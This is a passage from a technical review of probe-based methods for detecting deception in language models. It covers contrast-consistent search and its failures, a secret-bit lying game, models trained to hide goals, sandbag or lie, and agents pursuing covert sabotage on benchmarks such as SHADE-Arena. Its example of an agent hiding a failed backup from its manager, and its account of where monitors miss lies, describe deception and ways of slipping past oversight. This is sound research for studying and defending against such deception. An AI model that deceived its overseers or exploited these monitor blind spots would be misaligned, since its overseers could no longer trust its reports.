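Identifiability theorems don't rule this out, because their assumptions concern the contexts in the data. The predictions hold if every possible action, including future ones, changes only one recovered variable. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which every context used for recovery changes only one recovered variable, but the model fails under another action. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result using log ratios like the ones above. Two models that agree on all the observed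 contexts also agree on a new one exactly when the equations linking their log ratios still hold there. Whether they hold depends on the assumptions about how contexts change the latent variables.

It is also unclear which actions should count as reducing intent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that developers might try to increase a model's honesty through reinforcement learning from human feedback or constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. There is no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

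This lets the developer explain away a failed prediction. If training lowers the recovered variable and the agent still hides the failed backup, the developer can reply that training must have changed something else too, so it wasn't an intervention on intent alone. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the predicted effect, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. Accepting only explanations in which an action changes a single variable avoids this problem, but an action that really changes several can then refute an otherwise reasonable model. The developer could specify before the experiment which training methods and prompts count as reducing intent, and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the model.

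## Consistency rules and labels that fit several features equally well

Logical consistency is a constraint that requires neither interventions nor labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's representation of truth should give them opposite values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to look for what a model represents as true. A monitor could compare the result with the model's output to catch statements that the model represents as false.

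### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question q it forms two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and does the same for "No", because the final word would otherwise be the most obvious difference between the two. It then fits a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, by minimising the average over all questions of

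[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A low loss doesn't show which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one.

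Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrong answers in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to satisfy the same consistency rule.

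Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule by itself excludes no yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be any such feature, with value 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The first term of the loss is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The second is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal. Its prediction for every question is h(q).

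A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. It assumes that the second term of the loss treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. The original version doesn't, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a flaw. Under this assumption, replacing both p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with one minus their values reverses the probe's answer to a question without changing the loss. This works for any set of questions, so any probe can be altered to give any chosen answers with the same loss.

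These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Linearity does exclude some features. If mentioning an animal shifts the "Yes" and "No" activations by the same vector, a linear probe can't use that shift to give the two texts opposite scores. Linearity does not exclude truth or agreement with a particular person's opinion in this way, because each holds for exactly one of the two texts.

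Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe found in training depends on inductive biases, and that these biases might favour a probe that tracks the model's knowledge. However, they know of no robust argument that the biases do. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentangled representations.

### The Banana and Alice experiments

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (2023) tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, CCS instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods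 that don't use the consistency rule, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also mostly found the added word.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, at random, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of that text. Earlier examples showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

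This is strong evidence that CCS can find something other than knowledge, but weaker evidence that it finds the beliefs of characters. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment could simply be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The effect also varied between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was further trained to follow instructions, needed several repetitions of Alice's opinion before the probes clearly tracked it, and its accuracy stayed high in the third experiment.

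Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules, such as one for how "and" works, would be enough to identify the model's own beliefs, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent. A model playing the technician Sam may represent everything Sam would say about the backup, and those answers also obey the laws of logic. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might have few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list, since predicting internet text rewards a model for tracking what many different groups believe.

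Later methods have not removed the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a better way to subtract distracting features, but notes that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer techniques on Llama 3.1 models. When a character in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation reduced the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points. Almost every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

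Prominence is a poor guide to intent to mislead, which may be both rare and faint. Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which at least 99% of the examples were safe. No method that relied on this unlabelled data had an AUROC above 0.75, while a probe trained on labels from an easier task reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice such failures, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme failure of a method that searches for labels that are consistent and easy to predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

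### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Labels for truth would rule out Banana and Shed, because the added words are unrelated to which answers are right, but they wouldn't rule out a feature that matches the truth on every labelled example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and built a game to study it. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit if an ally asks for it and the opposite bit if a rival does. The model answers with one of two letters whose meaning changes at random from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

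| Label | Ally, bit 1 | Ally, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a developer fits a probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest. The two rows are identical on those trials, so fitting a "truth probe" gives the same weights as fitting a "prescribed-answer probe", no matter how many ally trials the developer adds.

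On rival trials the labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two AUROCs together. Let A be a random rival trial with bit 1, B a random rival trial with bit 0, and s the probe's score. As a detector of the true bit, the probe has an AUROC of

P(s(A) > s(B)) + ½·P(s(A) = s(B)).

As a detector of the prescribed answer, it should rank B above A, so its AUROC is

P(s(B) > s(A)) + ½·P(s(A) = s(B)).

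The two AUROCs add up to one, because either A scores higher, B scores higher or they tie. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on new rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

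The second probe isn't just the first with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would get the rival trials right but get the ally trials wrong if the original worked on them. A linear probe also can't compute the true bit from only the prescribed answer and the questioner's role, because the bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The last layer must therefore contain some further information about the bit.

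Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which of the two labels a fitted probe will follow. In the first Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe still tracked the truth in the middle layers. Its AUROC on rival trials fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the end. The late layers prepare the model's answer, so it makes sense that a probe there picks up the answer. The probe could be tracking either the prescribed answer or the one the model was about to give, since the two were the same on every rival trial.

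In another case, a version of Llama-3.1-8B gave rivals the same answer whatever the true bit was. That answer was wrong about half the time (46.5%), which looked like deception. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.815 on this model's rival trials. Because a constant answer can look like deception, Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each value of the true bit.

### Refitted and frozen probes

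Developers who monitor a series of prompts or model versions have to decide whether to fit a new probe each time or reuse an old one. Jayabahu compared the two options on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing its weights, using 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, one of which served as the reference. For each of the others, Jayabahu scored the rival trials twice, once with a probe fitted on that wording's ally trials and once with a frozen probe fitted on the reference wording.

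The refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, which alone would suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the probes were fitted. A developer who tested only on honest behaviour would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

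Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. In a variant of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers in the prompt. Probes frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this variant, while new probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. Jayabahu suggests reporting both results. If only the refitted probe's score drops, the fit is the likely cause. If the frozen probe's score drops too, the activations may have changed, though they may still contain the truth in another direction.

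### What the game leaves open

The main experiment doesn't show that the model believed anything, because the prompt states the bit and the successful probe may be reading a copy of it. In the comparison variant, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only by layer 24, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated the bit, which is some evidence against mere copying. But the Gemma model in that variant was instructed to deceive, had no reward training, and lied on only about half of its rival trials. Reward training on this variant failed to produce a model that reliably told allies the truth and told rivals falsehoods.

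Mixed fitting also used about 700 examples, compared with 350 for ally fitting, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The proof doesn't depend on sample size, so ally labels clearly can't separate the two readings, but it is less clear how much of the measured improvement comes from separating them. Mixed fitting needed the correct labels for rival trials as well, and developers may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has caught lying.

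The direction that best recovered the bit also had little influence on the answers. At the doses and layers tested, adding it to the reward-trained counterpart of the last-mentioned Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. More importantly, the label is the secret bit, not whether the model is lying or means to mislead. A monitor would still have to compare the recovered bit with the answer, and that comparison would not distinguish a joke from a lie.

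### When the label is the instruction

Many deception probes are instead trained to predict which instruction the model received. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) presented the same factual statement as the model's own words after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained the probe to predict the instruction, leaving out the last five tokens to keep the statement's ending out of the probe's input. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance on separate deception tests, and the choice of facts only 2.5%.

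They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent and not the content of the statements. The design does support ruling out content, since the statement is the same under both instructions and its truth therefore can't reveal the label. But a probe that only recognises an instruction to deceive would also depend heavily on the instruction's wording. In the training data, "intends to deceive" and "has instructions to deceive" are the same label, and the model didn't choose the statement.

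If the model writes its own answers, the two labels can come apart. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when half the trials have each instruction and the deceptive one really does call for a lie:

γ = ½·[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of trials on which the model lies under each instruction. In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of trials can show which label a probe follows. Jayabahu treats 25 such trials as a bare minimum. Collecting them would take about 120 trials in total here, or 2,500 if γ were 0.99, and would be impossible if the model always obeyed the instruction.

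Jayabahu also tested whether probes trained on the instruction could detect when Gemma had lied. Among trials with the deceptive instruction, a probe tested on one new wording ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.607. Another probe, tested on a different wording, scored 0.080, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. These are two fits in one small game, but they are good evidence that predicting the instruction differs from detecting the lie.

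### Designing examples that disagree

Labels can distinguish two features only through examples that the features would label differently. If two candidate labels match on every example used to fit the probe, any loss function gives them the same best probe. If they differ on only 2% of the examples, a probe that follows the wrong label is still 98% accurate, and fitting may select it if its feature is easier to read from the activations. The test set also needs examples where the labels differ, or the mistake won't show.

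A safer design uses pairs in which falsehood, instruction and role-play stay the same and only intent differs. If the design separates intent from each of these one at a time, a probe could still learn a combination, such as "a false sentence outside fiction". The example of the agent with the failed backup can supply suitable pairs.

| Same in both examples | With intent to mislead | Without intent to mislead |
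|---|---|---|
| False sentence, no instruction, no role | The manager hasn't seen the log, and the agent says "Yes, it worked." | The manager has just read the log aloud, and the agent says "Yes, it worked" as a joke. |
| True sentence, no instruction, no role | The manager asks whether the backup worked, and the agent says "It started at two, right on schedule." | A manager who knows about the failure asks when the backup started, and the agent gives the same answer. |
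| False sentence, instruction to hide failures | The agent obeys and tells a manager who hasn't seen the log "Yes, it worked." | A manager who has seen the log and the instruction asks for a demonstration, and the agent says "Yes, it worked." |
| False sentence, role of Sam | The agent, as Sam, tells a real customer "Yes, it worked." | The manager asks for a scene about a lying technician, and the agent writes the same line for Sam. |
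| True sentence, manager hasn't seen the log | The agent says "It started at two, right on schedule." | The agent says "No, it failed." |

A probe that reads only falsehood, instruction and role-play, in any combination, gives both members of each pair the same score. In the first four pairs, intent is present exactly when the listener doesn't know what is really going on, so a probe could pass those four by detecting an uninformed listener. The fifth pair prevents this by keeping the manager uninformed in both examples.

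One candidate feature still fits all five pairs. In every example with intent, the answer is likely to leave somebody with a false belief, so a probe could be detecting the answer's likely effect rather than its purpose. To separate the two, the developer needs answers that mislead by accident. Suppose the agent misreads the manager's question as being about the starting time and replies "It started at two, right on schedule". This conversation is word for word the same as one in the table but has a different label, so nobody can assign the label from the text alone.

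### Who could label intent?

Each available source of labels measures something slightly different. Whoever writes the prompt knows what the model was instructed to do, and a fact-checker knows whether the answer is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses another language model as the judge. In one of its evaluations, an answer counts as deceptive if the judge is more than 90% confident that it contains a falsehood, and as honest if the judge is less than 10% confident. This avoids borderline cases but would label both honest mistakes and lies as deceptive.

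The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can give better evidence of intent. If the model writes "I'll mention the start time so that the manager stops asking", the label is fairly clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models they studied, but warn that labelling everything else as honest would mislabel deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A probe could then score well just by recognising explicit talk of deceiving. In an evaluation of models trained to hide a goal, *Telling FIBS* keeps only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flags and the honest denials that it doesn't flag. This makes the labels cleaner, but they can't be used to measure how well the probes detect lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

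Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and hide it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that others had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex.

They therefore trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended belief in 78% of these tasks. This is fairly good evidence of a belief, since the tasks gave the model no reason to fake it. It is weaker evidence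 of intent, because the denial could still be a trained reflex.

Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing a reflex from a strategy by changing what the listener believes. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The equivalent test for the backup agent would use a manager who has already seen the log.

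Such a test describes the agent's behaviour over many runs and doesn't label any single answer. Suppose the agent hides the failure in 60 of 100 runs when the manager hasn't seen the log, and in 5 of 100 when the manager has. Most of the 60 seem to depend on the manager's ignorance, but roughly 5 might have happened anyway, and the test doesn't show which ones. Changing the prompt may also have altered the agent's beliefs or led it to treat the scene as fiction.

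Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that affects all of these sources. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build verified test cases only from lies that are detectable in some setting. In their own experiments, a judge that read the chain of thought did best, partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select the lies. If a lie leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or other behaviour, a developer can't check the probe's output and has to assume that the probe works as it does on lies that could be verified.

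## How well deception probes transfer to new kinds of deception

A developer can also train a probe on one kind of deception and test it on another. This gives indirect evidence about uniqueness, because a probe that detects a mixture of intent to deceive and role-play should fail when one occurs without the other.

Suppose that intent s₁ and role-play s₂ are each 0 or 1, and that a probe learned the score s₁ + s₂ from data in which they always occurred together. How badly it fails on new data depends on which one occurs without the other.

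| New test set | Scores of deceptive answers | Scores of honest answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role-play at all | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Role-play in half of each group | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.875 |
| Role-play only in the honest answers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The remix scores perfectly on the first test, because a variable that never changes can't affect the ranking. On the last test set, a probe with the score s₁ + 2s₂ would rank every honest answer above every deceptive one, giving an AUROC of 0.

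A probe's failure to transfer to a new kind of deception is also ambiguous, because a probe that has recovered one kind exactly will still miss another if the model represents it separately.

### From simple facts to insider trading

Much of this work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), whose probes later raised false alarms on sarcasm. Natarajan and colleagues recount that the probe trained on simple facts with honest or deceptive instructions had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). These scenarios look nothing like the training facts, so the probe can't have relied on cues specific to them.

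The reported detection rates were less reliable. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% rate on a role-playing test only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from single tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

Some transfer may also be easier than it looks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes trained on similar instruction pairs. Four scored above 0.95 on a dataset called AI Liar, but the best score on the role-playing test was 0.706. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, so a probe that detects deceptive instructions would do well. In the role-playing test, the deception is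 in the answer itself. Model size may also matter, since the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on that test with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Eight to fifteen components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why transfer fails in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on the activations for 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive, and tested it on three other datasets. In the first, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must report on the trade (AUROC 0.706). In the second, the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong (0.874). The third tests sandbagging (0.606).

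Yoo and Skapars found a better signal in the activations. They computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations, then trained new probes on those components with labels from each test dataset. These probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

Next they looked for a small set of components on which a role-play probe would transfer. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. At each step they refitted the probe's weights on role-play data only. The search stopped after 15, 8 and 14 components on average. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on the trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the targets.

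So the role-play data were compatible with a probe that transfers, but ordinary training produced a different one, partly because the sample was small. With 231 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a probe's weights can change in at least 3,865 independent directions without affecting its scores on the training data. More role-play examples would reduce this freedom, but they can't resolve perfect aliasing.

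The search used target labels, which limits what we can conclude from it. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 components out of 100, so the labels supplied a lot of information even though they never set the weights. Yoo and Skapars measured performance on examples the search hadn't used, which rules out a chance fit, but those examples came from the same dataset and shared its peculiarities. A developer worried about an unknown kind of deception has no such labels, and Yoo and Skapars call the result an upper bound.

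The search also provides little evidence for a single shared deception subspace. No component appears in the final lists for all three datasets, and the two insider-trading lists share no components. Five components appear in two lists each, but randomly chosen lists of the same lengths would produce about four such overlaps. The lists might contain interchangeable components, so the small overlap isn't evidence against a shared variable either.

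A fairer test used no target data. A language model described each component from the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. With a probe on the 19 top-rated components, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. One of these components contrasted denying something with giving details, and another reflected hedged, defensive wording. Honest speakers also deny things and hedge, so the better probe may rely on a more widespread cue for deception without isolating intent.

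### Up to a hundred directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count the directions that predict deception. They asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were more than 90% accurate. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 2.5 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 2.5 14B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

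One reading is redundancy, because a single variable can produce many such directions. Suppose two entries of an activation are noisy copies of the same variable s:

x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂

where the noise terms are independent and n₂ has twice the standard deviation of n₁. The best linear readout of s is 4x₁ + x₂. Removing its direction leaves

x₁ − 4x₂ = −3s + n₁ − 4n₂,

which still depends on s, so a second probe can find it. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead leaves x₁ − x₂ = n₁ − n₂, which contains no s at all. More generally, with two classes one can always remove the direction that connects their averages. A linear probe trained with the usual logistic loss then does no better than a constant score. The number of rounds therefore depends on the removal method and is not a count of variables.

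Models may also represent several kinds of deception separately. Boxo and colleagues' experiment can't show this, because all its deceptive examples are of the same kind. A third possibility is that the probes detect cues that merely correlate with deception. An argument for a wrong answer may be vaguer than one for the right answer, or cite weaker evidence, and each difference could have its own direction in the activations. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit prompts strongly influenced the results and that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception. Redundancy and correlated cues both fit their result well.

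*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for separate signals. Ying and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth, such as facts, definitions and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other types but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They then removed the directions that worked for all or several types and trained new probes on single types. These probes were accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others.

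Redundancy alone can't explain this, because copies of one variable would have worked for every type. The remaining directions may still reflect cues specific to each dataset, since a language model wrote most of the statements. Steering gives weak evidence that the model uses some of these directions. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the type-specific directions slightly increased the preference for right answers over wrong ones, while steering along the general direction reduced it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also finds that truth directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions. But these results all concern truth, and models could represent intent to mislead differently.

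### The case for targeted probes

If there are several kinds of deception, developers might do better with a separate probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The probe built from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instruction pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984 across datasets. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

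The last figure overestimates how well a probe would do in a new setting, because the researchers used each dataset's own labels to choose the best probe. In a fairer test, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe written for a type beat the original probe on 12 of these datasets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. This is moderate evidence that probes can target specific types, but not that there are 16 separate variables, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave highly correlated scores.

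More varied instruction pairs don't reliably improve a general detector. When Cooney and colleagues tried the pairs from Natarajan and colleagues on 31 models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Moustafa and colleagues also argue against relying on a single detector. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. At the deeper of two layers, a linear probe scored 0.84 on a game in which the model must convince the user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 on a dataset in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A probe trained on part of that dataset scored 0.95, although the comparison isn't exact because it read the activations after a follow-up question. They conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to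 ordinary fabrications.

Data in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) suggest a simpler explanation. In the Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct version of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that flags every denial as a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and one that treats denials as honest has an AUROC of 0.084. Probes trained in the same way scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, so both results could come from the wording of the answers.

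To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe still scored 0.779. This is some evidence for a signal beyond the wording, but it is weaker than the gap between 0.779 and 0.5 suggests, because 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. The lies and honest answers were also given to different questions, so differences in topic may explain part of the result.

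Al Zami and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for the same Llama model on each of six datasets. The probes averaged 0.983 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. Training on five datasets together raised the average on the remaining one to 0.850, which suggests that narrow training data explain part of the failure to transfer.

### A detector trained on 163,016 transcripts

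*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trained probes on a much broader dataset than earlier work. It used 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of data, labelled by whether the final answer contains a falsehood that can be identified from the rest of the conversation or common knowledge. Models other than the one being probed wrote nearly all of the transcripts. The study compared probes ranging from linear ones to small transformers that read many layers and tokens. At test time, the researchers often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

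The best probe did well on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which agents secretly pursue a harmful side task. Its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with more training data when the researchers reached the full training set. The harmless examples included the early steps of sabotage runs, before the agent started on its side task, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the secret instruction. But since the action-only monitor did almost as well, these tests provide little evidence about whether the probe recovered a hidden variable.

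Three other tests are designed to keep the answer out of the transcript. In the first, the model gives the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then sees a hint that favors a different answer. The probe must detect whether the model's final answer matches its original belief. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe scored near the maximum, and so did a simple comparison of how likely the model was to admit or deny relying on the hint.

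The second test uses politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models sometimes repeat official positions. All the probe designs scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Here an informed reader can tell the label from the transcript, because another language model assigned the labels from the answers. A probe might therefore be responding to the style of an official statement.

The third test is the most informative. It uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so it's impossible to tell from the text alone which denials are lies. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at maths. Earlier probes had done worse on similar models. Cooney and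 colleagues, who had trained seven of the eight versions, found that an older type of probe scored 0.91 on lies the model was prompted to tell but 0.75 on lies it was trained to tell.

A probe could pass the third test by detecting a topic that the model's training had made important. One of the eight versions helps rule this out, because it steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaves normally with free users. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. A probe that only detected the topic should have flagged both. This is fairly good evidence that the probe tracks whether the goal is active, but it may be detecting the active goal itself rather than a belief that the denial is false.

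The failure on maths is harder to interpret. *Telling FIBS* argues that this model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when someone only asks about it. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. But that example is also evidence against the model's denial, and the probe had learned from contradictions of this kind. Blaming the low score on the label rather than the probe would also make it hard to show that the probe had failed.

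The model's own probabilities for admitting and denying a lie were about as informative as the probe across the eight versions (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908). The probe may therefore be measuring how likely the model is to admit a lie. *Telling FIBS* also covers only known falsehoods, not misleading truths.

These results are consistent with there being several kinds of deception, because a single successful transformer can use one feature in some conversations and a different feature in others. On Kimi K3, the linear design scored 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while the two designs that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98. On most of the larger models, however, the linear design came within 0.05 of the best design.

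### What good transfer can establish

A single direction that works on every dataset can still combine several variables. Ying and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies that the narrower probes had failed on. Suppose sycophantic lies change the activation by a₁ = (1, 0) and other lies change it by a₂ = (0, 1). The probe w = (1, 1) detects both, even though the two changes are orthogonal. Such a probe exists whenever the directions are linearly independent, a condition that is easy to meet in thousands of dimensions. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of this kind, which would explain why it steers the model poorly.

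Transfer to a kind of deception left out of training is better evidence of a shared variable, because the probe could not have learned a separate direction for it. But the shared variable need not be deception. Al Zami and colleagues built directions without using any examples from their test datasets, by asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play contrasting roles and subtracting the average activations. They then fitted only the sign and scale on one dataset and tested on the others. With the knowledge denials left out, a direction based on sycophantic roles averaged 0.936, slightly above the 0.917 of one that included deceptive roles. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that a single axis for harmful behaviour helps probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. The shared variable might be whether the model is playing a disreputable character,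 which would predict lies in any benchmark where only such characters lie.

A probe can also do well without access to the deceiving model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's activations. A probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Gemini's intent could affect this score only through what Gemini wrote.

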